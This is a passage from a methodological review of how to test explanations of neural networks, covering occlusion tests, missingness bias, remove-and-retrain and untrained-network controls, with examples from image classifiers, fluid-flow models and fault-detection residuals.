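Engineers who monitor machines have dealt with this problem for decades. They usually define a residual as the difference between a measurement and the value a model of the machine predicts from other measurements. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) explains that the residual should ideally be zero during normal operation, but sensor noise and model errors make statistical tests necessary. According to *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off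 Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024), false alarms and missed faults are unavoidable because faults and disturbances both contribute to the residual. Some residuals also have the same blind spot that occurs with a wide constant gap, since they react when a fault begins but return to zero while it continues.

The field separates detecting a fault from isolating it, which means working out which fault it is. Isolation normally takes several residuals, each designed to ignore a different measurement. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, gives the example of an electric motor that moves a flap to control the air pressure in an aircraft cabin. One residual is

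r₁ = U − RI − kω,

where U is the voltage, I the current, ω the motor's speed, R its electrical resistance and k a magnetic constant. The position of the flap doesn't appear in this equation, so a faulty position sensor has no effect on r₁. Three further residuals leave out other measurements. The equations predict a different pattern for each of the three sensor faults below.

| Fault | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ |
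|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage sensor is off | Changes | No change | Changes | No change |
| Current sensor is off | Changes | Changes | No change | No change |
| Flap position sensor is off | No change | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Motor's resistance has risen | Changes | No change | Changes | No change |

An error in the voltage sensor and a change in the motor's resistance give the same pattern. Isermann therefore adds running estimates of the resistance and other motor properties. Even then, the two faults differ in only one symptom. With eight symptoms in total and a set of diagnostic rules, the system could distinguish ten faults.

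The marks in a residual map can also distinguish between causes, as the three marks of a lost reading distinguish it from a single source. But someone has to work out the pattern for each possible cause in advance. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) does this by building a separate detector for each fault and treating all the other faults as disturbances to cancel. Singh and colleagues gave no such patterns for noise, sources or faulty sensors.

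Sometimes no such design exists. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves that if a fault's effect on the measurements overlaps in a certain way with the effects it must be separated from, no fixed weighted sum of those measurements and their rates of change can isolate it at that moment. More information must then come from elsewhere. For the cabin valve, when the voltage is nearly constant, Isermann suggests briefly applying a test signal to the motor and watching the response. A researcher with only a stored image can't do this, but might be able to check the sensor's log or take the measurement again.

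## Does the response to a gap show what the network relies on?

A mark on an activation map can show where data are missing, but not whether the network's output depends on them. For that, an experimenter also has to measure the output. The simplest way is occlusion sensitivity, which involves covering one part of the input, running the network again and recording how much the output changes. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when the dog's face is covered, the network seems to rely on the face.

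This inference can be wrong in both directions. The score may fall because covering part of the picture makes it look strange. The score may also stay high even though the network normally uses the covered part, because the rest of the picture contains other evidence for the same answer.

### A grey square on a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and ran their classifier at each position. They recorded the class that the network ranked highest and the probability it gave to the correct class. They also chose the layer 5 activation map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph, and added up its values for each position of the square. They could therefore compare the map's response directly with the output's.

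| Photograph | What the strongest map responded to | Where covering lowered the correct class's probability most |
|---|---|---|
| A Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| A car | Text on the car | A wheel |
| Several objects, including a dog | Faces | The dog |

When the square hid the Pomeranian's face but not the ball, the top answer became "tennis ball". This answer fits what was still visible, so a reaction to the grey square alone would not explain it.

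In the other two photographs, the map and the output were sensitive to different places. Zeiler and Fergus point out that the classifier uses many maps, so the strongest one does not necessarily determine the output. Anyone who had watched only the strongest map would have concluded that the network recognised the car by its text. Singh and colleagues' missing-data test has the same weakness because it recorded only a map.

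Zeiler and Fergus also used gaps to test whether the network treats the same body part alike in different pictures. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each, such as the left eye. For each photograph, they subtracted the activations of the covered version from those of the original and kept only the signs of the differences. They then compared the signs between every pair of photographs to get a score, which is lower when covering the part changes the activations more consistently.

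| Covered part | Disagreement in layer 5 | Disagreement in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

They concluded that layer 5 matches up parts of the face to some degree. The advantage almost disappears in layer 7, and they suggested this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

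The position of the eyes could more simply explain at least some of the result. Layer 5 keeps the layout of the photograph, and dogs facing the camera probably have their eyes in similar places. Covering the eyes would then change the maps in similar positions each time, while random covers would change them in different positions. Layer 7 doesn't keep this layout, so covering the eyes would not have the same advantage there. Covering the same random position in all five photographs would have tested this explanation.

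### Blacking out the surroundings of a camera

Sundararajan and colleagues used a gap to check whether the areas of their camera photograph with the largest gradients mattered. When they zeroed these areas, which lay to the left of the camera and above it, the score for "reflex camera" rose from 0.9938 to 0.9966.

This is good evidence that the network did not need those areas. The black regions could have hidden a real dependence only if their own effect had made up for the lost information. Blacking out the surroundings also cut the combined probability of all the other classes by almost half, from 0.0062 to 0.0034.

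A fall in the score would have been harder to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared integrated gradients with ordinary gradients on 150 photographs. For each method, they blacked out the 5000 highest-ranked pixels, about a tenth of the image, 100 at a time. The score fell further with integrated gradients. But they warned that the altered images were often unnatural, and that the score might have dropped simply because the network had seen nothing like them in training.

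### When the cover changes the answer

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how serious this problem can be in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided photographs into 16×16-pixel patches and blacked out some of them. Scattered black squares make a picture look a little like a crossword, and the convolutional classifier ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing.

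The same thing happened across 10,000 photographs. As the researchers blacked out more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the image was missing, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. They changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, so the loss of important evidence can't be the main cause. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

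It also undermines methods that explain a classifier by blanking out parts of the image. LIME, a popular one, switches patches on and off at random, fits a linear formula that predicts the class score from the patches present, and uses the formula's weights as importance scores. Jain and colleagues repeated this with eight fill colours, using 1000 altered versions of each image. For ResNet-50, the patches LIME ranked highest with one colour agreed with those from another colour hardly better than random lists would. Removing the highest-ranked patches also changed the classifier's answers about as quickly as removing random ones.

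Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, estimated how much accuracy falls only because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour.

| Network | Test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete photographs | Complete | 76.68% |
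| Trained on complete photographs | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| Trained on photographs with 90% replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained enough information for a network to get most of the answers right. The original network failed almost completely because it had not learned to use pictures in that form.

In medicine, such a failure could make an explanation point to the wrong part of a scan. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as having a tumour. Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the transformer's answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An occlusion test would have counted those patches as evidence for the tumour.

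They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer before and after random masking. With p for the share of complete scans that receive a certain answer and q for the share after masking, the measure is

bias = sum over all answers of q × ln(q/p).

If the network labels half the complete scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the result is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the shares stayed the same. Some shift can be legitimate, because masks sometimes hide the tumour, and a scan with no visible tumour should look healthier. Sridhar and colleagues therefore also used masks that avoided the central patches most likely to contain the tumour, and the shift towards "healthy" persisted.

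### Other ways to fill a gap

Changing the colour of the gap does little to solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tried the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and got much the same result as with black. Zero is not inherently neutral in a network with biases, or when only part of the image is missing.

A blurred region looks more natural, and blurring reduced but didn't remove the bias in ResNet-50. But blurring leaves some information behind. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of many photographs after blurring the whole image. If the score stays high, the network may not rely on the region, or it may be using information that remains after blurring.

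Realistic fills avoid obvious edges and flat patches. Some methods use a second network to paint plausible content into the gap, while others average the classifier's output over many possible fills. But if a dog's face is removed, the second network may paint it back in based on the body, and the test would then suggest that the face didn't matter even if the classifier relies on it. Sridhar and colleagues note that such methods are often complex and can add artefacts.

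Researchers in 2026 still fill in removed pixels differently, sometimes in tests with the same name. In deletion, a common test of attribution maps, an experimenter removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the class score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the original version as setting the pixels to zero. *FRInGe* (2026) follows the same protocol but replaces each pixel with an average over a surrounding window about a tenth of the image's width. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the average of each colour channel in its deletion test. For a related test, it estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. Scores from these tests are not directly comparable, even for the same network and photograph.

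FRInGe partly corrects for what remains after blurring by rescaling the class scores. If the original image scores 0.9 and the fully blurred image scores 0.3, a partly blurred image that scores 0.6 gets a value of 0.5, because it is halfway between them. This puts scores from different photographs on a common scale, but it doesn't show how much of a drop comes from lost information and how much from the picture being unfamiliar to the network.

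A vision transformer doesn't need a fill value for missing patches, because its tokens don't have to form a complete grid. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the missing patches before the first attention layer and left the others with their original position labels. The transformer's prediction usually stayed the same even when much of the image was missing, and when it changed, the new prediction was related to the original. LIME's explanations no longer depended on the fill colour, but this was guaranteed because there was no fill. Better evidence that the explanations had improved was that removing the patches LIME ranked highest now changed the prediction much faster than removing random ones.

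Convolutional networks can't drop tokens, because their kernels need a complete grid. In a transformer, if a gap covers only part of a patch, the experimenter must either drop the whole token or keep some pixels that should be missing. The comparison with ResNet-50 also changed both the architecture and the treatment of the gap. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer with blacked-out patches already had much less bias than ResNet-50, so dropping tokens accounts for only part of the improvement. Blacking out patches is still not safe in a transformer, as the tumour scan shows.

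Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the output, leaving both the network and the fill unchanged. Their method, MCal, takes the list of class scores z and computes Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. They train W and b so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the network's answer for the complete one. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. MCal reduced the bias on scans, text and tables of medical data, often by more than changing the architecture did.

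The correction can obscure what the network relies on, because it is trained to restore the original answer even when the mask has hidden the tumour. It uses only the class scores, which limits how far it can do this, but the experimenter is now testing the network and the correction together. The correction also grows with the number of classes. For 1000 classes it would need about a million parameters, which could overfit the examples.

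### Retraining on incomplete pictures

Hooker and colleagues train networks on images with gaps, so that gaps are not unfamiliar at test time. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), tests whether an attribution method finds the important pixels. They remove the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network from random weights, and measure its accuracy, which should fall sharply if the ranking is good. They trained five networks for each ranking and each level of removal, and found that several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

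Retraining controls for the strangeness of inputs with gaps, but it tests a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses a generative network to supply replacement content, also applies ROAR but notes that the result is more informative about the key features in the dataset than about a particular classifier. For example, the original network might recognise huskies by the snow around them. With the snow removed from the training photographs, a new network could learn to recognise the dogs themselves and do just as well, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the original had ignored the snow.

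Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. They generated examples with 16 features. All 16 contained a shared random disturbance, but only four also contained the signal that determined the answer. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that contained no signal. The original linear model soon lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until the informative features were being removed. Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as an error that retraining corrects.

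But the original model probably did rely on some of those twelve features. Suppose one feature is signal plus disturbance and another is the disturbance alone. A model can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second feature from the first. The second feature contains no information about the answer by itself, but removing it ruins the calculation. After retraining, a model can cancel the disturbance using the features that remain. The fall in accuracy before retraining was a clue to how the original model worked, and retraining removed that clue.

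An attribution map that contains no information about the network can also get a good ROAR score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two-pixel images, in which each pixel is randomly 0 or 1 and the correct answer is the value of the left pixel. If a map marks the pixel that each network uses, which is the left for some networks and the right for others, removing the marked pixel removes the answer only when that pixel is the left one. If a map always marks the left pixel, regardless of the network, removing the marked pixel removes the answer every time, so this map gets a better score.

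Song and colleagues found the same effect in real photographs when they blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the existing map, so it can't add information about the network. But across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement under ROAR. They attribute this to the shape of the gaps, because ranking pixels by a blurred map removes connected areas instead of scattered pixels.

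### A task with a known answer

These disputes are hard to settle with photographs, because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, therefore made a task in which the rules determine the correct attribution. Each image has 65×65 pixels and contains squares and circles. Pixels inside a shape are 1 and all others are 0. A convolutional network has to decide whether the squares or the circles cover more area. Relative to a blank image, every pixel of a square is evidence for the answer "squares", and every pixel of a circle is evidence against it.

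They trained the network on 450,000 images, and it classified just over 99% of new ones correctly. They then compared attribution maps with the correct answer, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. For their example images, integrated gradients scored about 0.5 to 0.6. The best method, which passes the class score backwards through the network using different rules for different layers, scored 0.8 to 0.9. A version that counts only positive contributions scored 0.1 to 0.2, because it gave squares and circles the same sign.

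The most useful experiment for understanding fill values was a change of units. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that shapes became 0 and the background became −1, and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. For example, a unit with weights 2 and 3 and a bias of 1 gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 = 3 for the inputs 1 and 0. The shifted inputs are 0 and −1, and with a new bias of 6 the unit still gives 2 × 0 + 3 × (−1) + 6 = 3. The network's predictions stayed the same, just as a weather forecast shouldn't depend on whether temperatures are in kelvins or degrees Celsius.

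Several attribution maps changed completely. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero now gave no importance to the inside of the shapes, because those pixels equalled the baseline. A baseline of −1, the new value for empty background, would have restored the original map.

Mamalakis and colleagues did not run an occlusion test, but the same shift would change the result of one. In one of their images, the circle covers 342 pixels and the squares cover 255. Filling the circle with zeros erases it in the original units but changes nothing in the shifted units, where its pixels are already zero. Filling an empty 10×10 block of background with zeros there would draw a new square, bringing the squares to 355 pixels and reversing the correct answer. An experimenter who always used zero would conclude that the network relied on empty space and ignored the circle.

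The benchmark's correct attribution comes from the task, so it applies to the network only if the network solves the task in the intended way. High accuracy makes this more likely but doesn't prove it. A network might estimate a shape's area from the length of its outline and still get nearly every answer right. Mamalakis and colleagues' second task was to count long bands of water vapour in climate simulations. Experts had marked the bands on maps, but the researchers did not treat these markings as the correct attribution, because the network might have used patterns elsewhere.

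### Blood flow with one quarter missing

Alishiri and Arzani (2026), in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, ran an occlusion test on a problem closer to the physical equations of the 2020 study. They trained a convolutional network to predict the friction of blood on the wall of a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The network took a 36×36 grid of blood speeds on a plane through the aneurysm and produced a 36×36 grid of friction values. They used 200 snapshots of one simulated heartbeat for training and another 100 for testing.

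They divided the input into four equal zones, set one zone to zero at a time, and measured

importance of a zone = error with the zone at zero − error with the complete input.

Occlusion consistently gave the largest values for Zone 3, in the lower right. Kernel SHAP, which removes the zones in different combinations, also ranked Zone 3 first, as did a separate linear model whose prediction is an exact sum of contributions from the four zones. Occlusion and Kernel SHAP ranked Zone 1 second and Zone 4 last, but the linear model swapped those two.

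The agreement on Zone 3 fits the physics, since friction at the wall depends on how steeply the speed changes, and speed changes steeply in that zone. But the fill value may also have contributed. Alishiri and Arzani rescaled each snapshot so that its lowest speed was 0 and its highest was 1. Setting a zone to zero gave it the slowest speed in the snapshot. High speeds occurred mainly in Zone 3, so zeros probably changed that zone the most. Kernel SHAP used the same fill, which makes its agreement with occlusion less independent than it looks. Repeating the test with each zone's average flow in place of zeros would show how much the ranking depends on the fill value.

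Measuring the rise in error instead of the change in the prediction can also hide a response. If the true value is 5 and the network predicts 6, its error is 1. If covering a zone changes the prediction to 4, the error is still 1, so the zone gets an importance of zero even though covering it changed the output by 2.

How much a region matters also depends on the output, so a claim that a network relies on a region is incomplete unless the output is specified. In the linear model, the contribution of Zone 3 had a correlation of 0.84 with the predicted maximum friction on the wall, but almost zero with the predicted average friction.

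### When the evidence appears twice

Redundancy would remain a problem even if the gap were filled perfectly. Alishiri and Arzani point out that occlusion can underestimate the importance of an informative region if the network can get the same information elsewhere. For example, a classifier that uses wheels to recognize cars may not need any particular wheel, because a car has several.

Suppose a network detects two features, A and B, in a picture and outputs 1 or 0. Four simple rules give different results when the experimenter removes A or keeps only A.

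| Rule the network uses | Output without A | Output with only A |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | 1 | 1 |
| A and B are both necessary | 0 | 0 |
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 |
| Only B matters | 1 | 0 |

Removing A alone gives the same result for a network that can use either feature as for one that ignores A. It also doesn't show whether A is sufficient or needs B as well. Adding up the drops from single removals is also misleading. If the output was 1, the drops add up to 0 when either feature is enough and to 2 when both are necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer integrated gradients, whose values always add up to the change in the output.

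The column for keeping only A corresponds to insertion, a companion to the deletion test. The experimenter starts with a blurred image and restores pixels in order of importance to see how soon the original score returns. Running both tests can therefore expose redundancy that deletion alone would miss, although insertion also presents the network with unfamiliar images.

Shapley values average the effect of adding a feature over every possible order. If either of two features is enough, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. If both are necessary, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. Each feature receives 0.5 in both cases, so redundant features get credit, but the values don't show whether one feature would have been enough. An exact calculation also requires evaluating every combination of features. Four zones have only 16 combinations,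 but the 196 patches in a standard photograph have about 10⁵⁹, so researchers have to sample.

Song and colleagues' experiments with bird photographs show how redundant neighbouring pixels can be. The researchers removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area, and retrained the network each time.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy without scattered pixels | Accuracy without one rectangle |
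|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

The networks had trained on images with the same kind of gap, so unfamiliarity with the gaps is unlikely to explain the difference. A scattered pixel usually has neighbours of a similar colour, so losing it removes little information, whereas a large rectangle can remove the whole bird. Covering one pixel at a time might suggest that no pixel matters, even though the network depends on the pixels as a group.

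A sliding square deals with this kind of redundancy by removing neighbouring patches together, but it can't remove two distant wheels of a car. To find such pairs, the experimenter has to cover several places at once. With 196 patches, there are 19,110 possible pairs and more than 1.2 million groups of three, so it helps to start with a specific guess about which parts can replace each other.

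## Would a network that had learned nothing respond in the same way?

A researcher can check whether a response depends on training by repeating the test on an untrained control, a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the control responds in the same way, the architecture or the input explains the response, so the response is not evidence of learning. This check takes little extra effort because the control needs no training, but Singh and colleagues did not do it. The check became well known in image recognition in 2018, when researchers found that some popular attribution maps hardly changed after they randomised the network's weights.

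### Attribution maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of a trained Inception-v3 classifier with random numbers, one block at a time, from the output back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the attribution maps and compared them with the originals. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced.

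Ordinary gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the input, which gives cleaner-looking pictures.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks, and ranking the pixels by absolute value still gave an order like the original one. But when they included the signs in the ranking, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The outline survives because the calculation includes the pixel values themselves. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights, so a white digit on a black background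 gives a digit-shaped map for any network.

They also trained smaller networks on images of digits and clothing after shuffling the labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. These networks got more than 95% of the training examples right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their integrated-gradient maps still showed the shape of the input, and the researchers warn that an analyst judging by eye could accept them as legitimate.

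Part of the explanation is that a convolution followed by ReLU can pick out edges without any training. For example, if a row of six pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, and a kernel has the arbitrary weights 2 and −1, the five weighted sums are 1, 1, −3, 5 and 5. ReLU blocks only the third, which lies across the edge. If the network's output is the total of the other four, its gradient with respect to a pixel is the sum of the weights applied to that pixel in those four sums. In the middle of each uniform region, that is 2 − 1 = 1. Blocking the third sum removes the weight of 2 from the last dark pixel's gradient, leaving −1, and the weight of −1 from the first bright pixel's gradient, leaving 2. The edge is therefore visible in the attribution map.

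Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for a 3×3 kernel. They also show that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produces images strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

### When both networks should give the same answer

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the maps for a trained and a random network can agree because both are correct. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so both maps may be correct if they highlight it. In that case, their agreement is not evidence against the method.

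They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. For this pair, the correct map should cover the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the check on ordinary images, passed it here because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random network.

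Both results can be true. Yona and Greenfeld showed that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, though they used only a few tasks and judged the maps mostly by eye. But if a random network would produce the same map for an ordinary photograph, a user still can't learn from that map what training added. Their argument also applies to gap tests. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is informative only if the two should respond differently, and a correct residual kernel and a random kernel should both mark a gap.

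Their objection depends on a random network being able to pick out the object in a picture. Cao and Wu (2021) measured how well one can do this in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*. They ran photographs through ResNet-50 with random weights and added up the 2048 activation maps of its last layer, position by position. They treated positions where the sum was above average as the object and compared the resulting box with the true one. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together.

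| Method | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, maps added up | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| Random network, maps added up | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| Whole photograph used as the box | 38.8% | 19.1% |
| Trained network, maps weighted for one class | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Random network, maps weighted for one class | 33.8% | 26.0% |

The third row matters because many of these photographs show one large object, so even a box around the whole picture is often correct. Relative to that baseline, the random network achieved about seven-tenths of the trained network's gain on ImageNet and almost nine-tenths on birds. A bright region over a bird is therefore weak evidence that a convolutional network has learned to recognise birds. The last two rows come from a different method, which weights each map by its contribution to the score for one class. This method therefore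 also depends on the final layer, and it failed with random weights.

Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects and that ReLU is more likely to output zero in smooth regions, especially after many layers. In support, they report that accuracy on birds fell from 41.8% to 22.6% when they replaced ReLU with the sigmoid function, which has an upper limit, and to 30.5% when they kept only the first stage of the network. But exact zeros can't be essential, because softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that never quite reaches zero, did even better, at 51.6%.

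The effect was much weaker in a vision transformer, which located 31.9% of the birds with random weights and 48.6% after training. A bright region is therefore stronger evidence of learning in some architectures than in others, and a researcher has to run the control to find out how strong it is.

### Better than random, but not because of the physics

A trained network can outperform its untrained control without having learned what the researcher was looking for. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, tested this with a network that predicts simulated two-dimensional fluid flow. The network takes the fluid's velocity at each point of a 64×64 grid and produces 128 activation maps, each of which Modgil averaged to a single number. It learned by predicting its own activation maps for a later moment, a common way to train "world models", which are networks meant to capture how a scene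 changes.

In the first study, Modgil tested whether the 128 averages contain information about physical quantities. For each quantity, Modgil fitted a linear formula to predict it from the averages, then used R² to measure how well the formula worked on new flows. The quantities included enstrophy, which measures how strongly the fluid rotates overall; palinstrophy, which measures how sharply the rotation varies from place to place; and the Okubo–Weiss fraction, which is the share of the area where rotation outweighs stretching.

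Modgil wrote down the criteria for success before opening the test data. The trained network had to beat the untrained one on at least three of five quantities, either by 0.20 or by halving the unexplained variance. The Okubo–Weiss fraction had to be among the three, so that a network could not pass just by measuring the strength of the flow.

The enstrophy score was 0.930 for the trained network and 0.727 for the untrained one, which met the threshold. Palinstrophy and the number of vortices also met it. The trained network failed on the Okubo–Weiss fraction, scoring 0.507 against the untrained network's 0.456. It also failed on the fluid's viscosity, tested with two successive frames, scoring 0.457 against 0.481.

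Another criterion concerned energy and enstrophy, which stay constant in a two-dimensional flow without friction. Modgil looked for combinations of the 128 averages that vary little during one simulation but differ between simulations, and calculated how closely the best of these combinations correlated with each quantity. For enstrophy, the correlation had to reach 0.8, but it was 0.356 in the trained network and 0.514 in the untrained one.

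The untrained network's best slow direction already had a correlation of 0.948 with energy. Energy is half the average squared velocity, and velocity is the network's input, so even random filters respond to it. Someone who examined only a trained network might have presented such a correlation as the discovery of a conservation law. In pilot runs, normalisation layers reduced the score for energy to 0.01 or 0.02, as we would expect from layers that erase a multiplier.

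Modgil also trained two networks without using real fluid dynamics. One learned to predict artificial motion in which each wave component of the flow simply faded and shifted at its own rate. The other was trained only on still frames and learned to give the same averages for shifted, rotated and reflected copies of a frame.

| Quantity | Untrained | Trained on real flow | Trained on artificial motion | Trained on still frames |
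|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Palinstrophy | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Number of vortices | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Okubo–Weiss fraction | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Training clearly helped, since all three trained networks beat the untrained one on the first three quantities. But training on real dynamics gave no advantage over training on artificial motion, and the network trained without motion did best. Without these two controls, the gain in enstrophy from 0.73 to 0.93 would have looked like evidence that the network had learned physics.

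The comparisons are somewhat uneven because the artificial motion changed more slowly from frame to frame, which made it easier to predict, and only the still-frame network received altered copies. Modgil limits the conclusion to this small encoder and this kind of flow. Even so, the experiment distinguishes learning the equation from merely learning something, which an untrained control can't do.

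### The dead salmon and the choice of control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some appeared significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks and argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with an error range and a control.

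Its opening example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations in each layer. They looked for correlations between the main patterns in these averages and whether a review was positive. Several had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. But chance alone would produce about ten such results in 200 comparisons. The usual statistical corrections would remove these findings.

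Other cases are harder to interpret, because the result is far better than chance but no better than a random network's. The researchers trained linear formulas to predict sentiment from each layer of the trained BERT, using 1000 sentences, and repeated this on 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. This is probably because random layers still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, and the words alone are a good clue to its sentiment.

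The paper's test counts how many controls do at least as well as the trained network. With B controls,

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random control networks matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The choice of score matters, because if it records only whether a map changes when data are missing, all 20 controls will normally match the trained network, and p will be 21/21, or 1.

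The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. All four apply to the 2020 tests.

| Failure | What it means | Example from the 2020 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result could change with other data or another training run | Each test used a single image |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | Two zero-sum kernels in a row cannot represent the heat equation |
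| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Many different kernels produce a stripe at a gap |
| Mismatch of measurement and claim | The measured quantity is not the one in the conclusion | The maps changed, and the conclusion was that the network is explainable |

More images would reduce the first problem, and a control would help with the last. Neither would help if the network cannot represent the equation, or if two explanations predict the same measurements.

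Randomising all the weights is only one possible control. A researcher can randomise a single block to find out whether that block matters, or use partly trained versions of the network to see when a response appears. Training on shuffled labels shows whether the response depends on the connection between inputs and answers. A researcher can also rotate a layer's activations at random, which mixes the units together but preserves the information in the layer as a whole. If a finding still holds after this rotation, it does not depend on particular units. Modgil's artificial motion is a more specific control, because it tests the trained network on motion without the physics.

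*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test "a low bar". Passing shows that a result is unlikely to come from a random network, but many incompatible explanations could pass. For example, Modgil's network passed the test for enstrophy, but the claim that it had learned fluid dynamics still had no support.

### One gap, five kernels

The 4×4 grid from the discussion of gaps is small enough to try several controls on the 2020 missing-data test. On the complete grid, the correct hyperbolic kernel gives a map of zeros. The experimenter deletes the row x = 1 and fills it with zeros, much as Singh and colleagues removed a band from the middle of their image. The table gives the map's average absolute value for the complete grid and the average change at the six positions the gap can affect.

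| Kernel | Top row | Bottom row | Complete grid | Change at the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Zero | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For a pattern moving the opposite way | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.6, −0.3 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| The same random kernel, shifted to sum to zero | 0.3, −0.6 | 0.4, −0.1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Four of the five kernels respond to the gap, including one for the wrong equation and two that represent no particular equation. With the opposite-way kernel, the top row of the map becomes 1, 1, 1 and the next row becomes 0, −0.25, −0.5. If plotted, the map would also look like it had a horizontal feature in the right place.

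The gap test therefore rules out only the zero kernel, which TIME's low training error had already ruled out before anyone deleted any data. TIME had to predict the sources, and a network with a blank map could not do that. The test still has some use, because a kernel of zeros gives a perfect zero-feature map for any image and would pass a check that looked only for a blank map.

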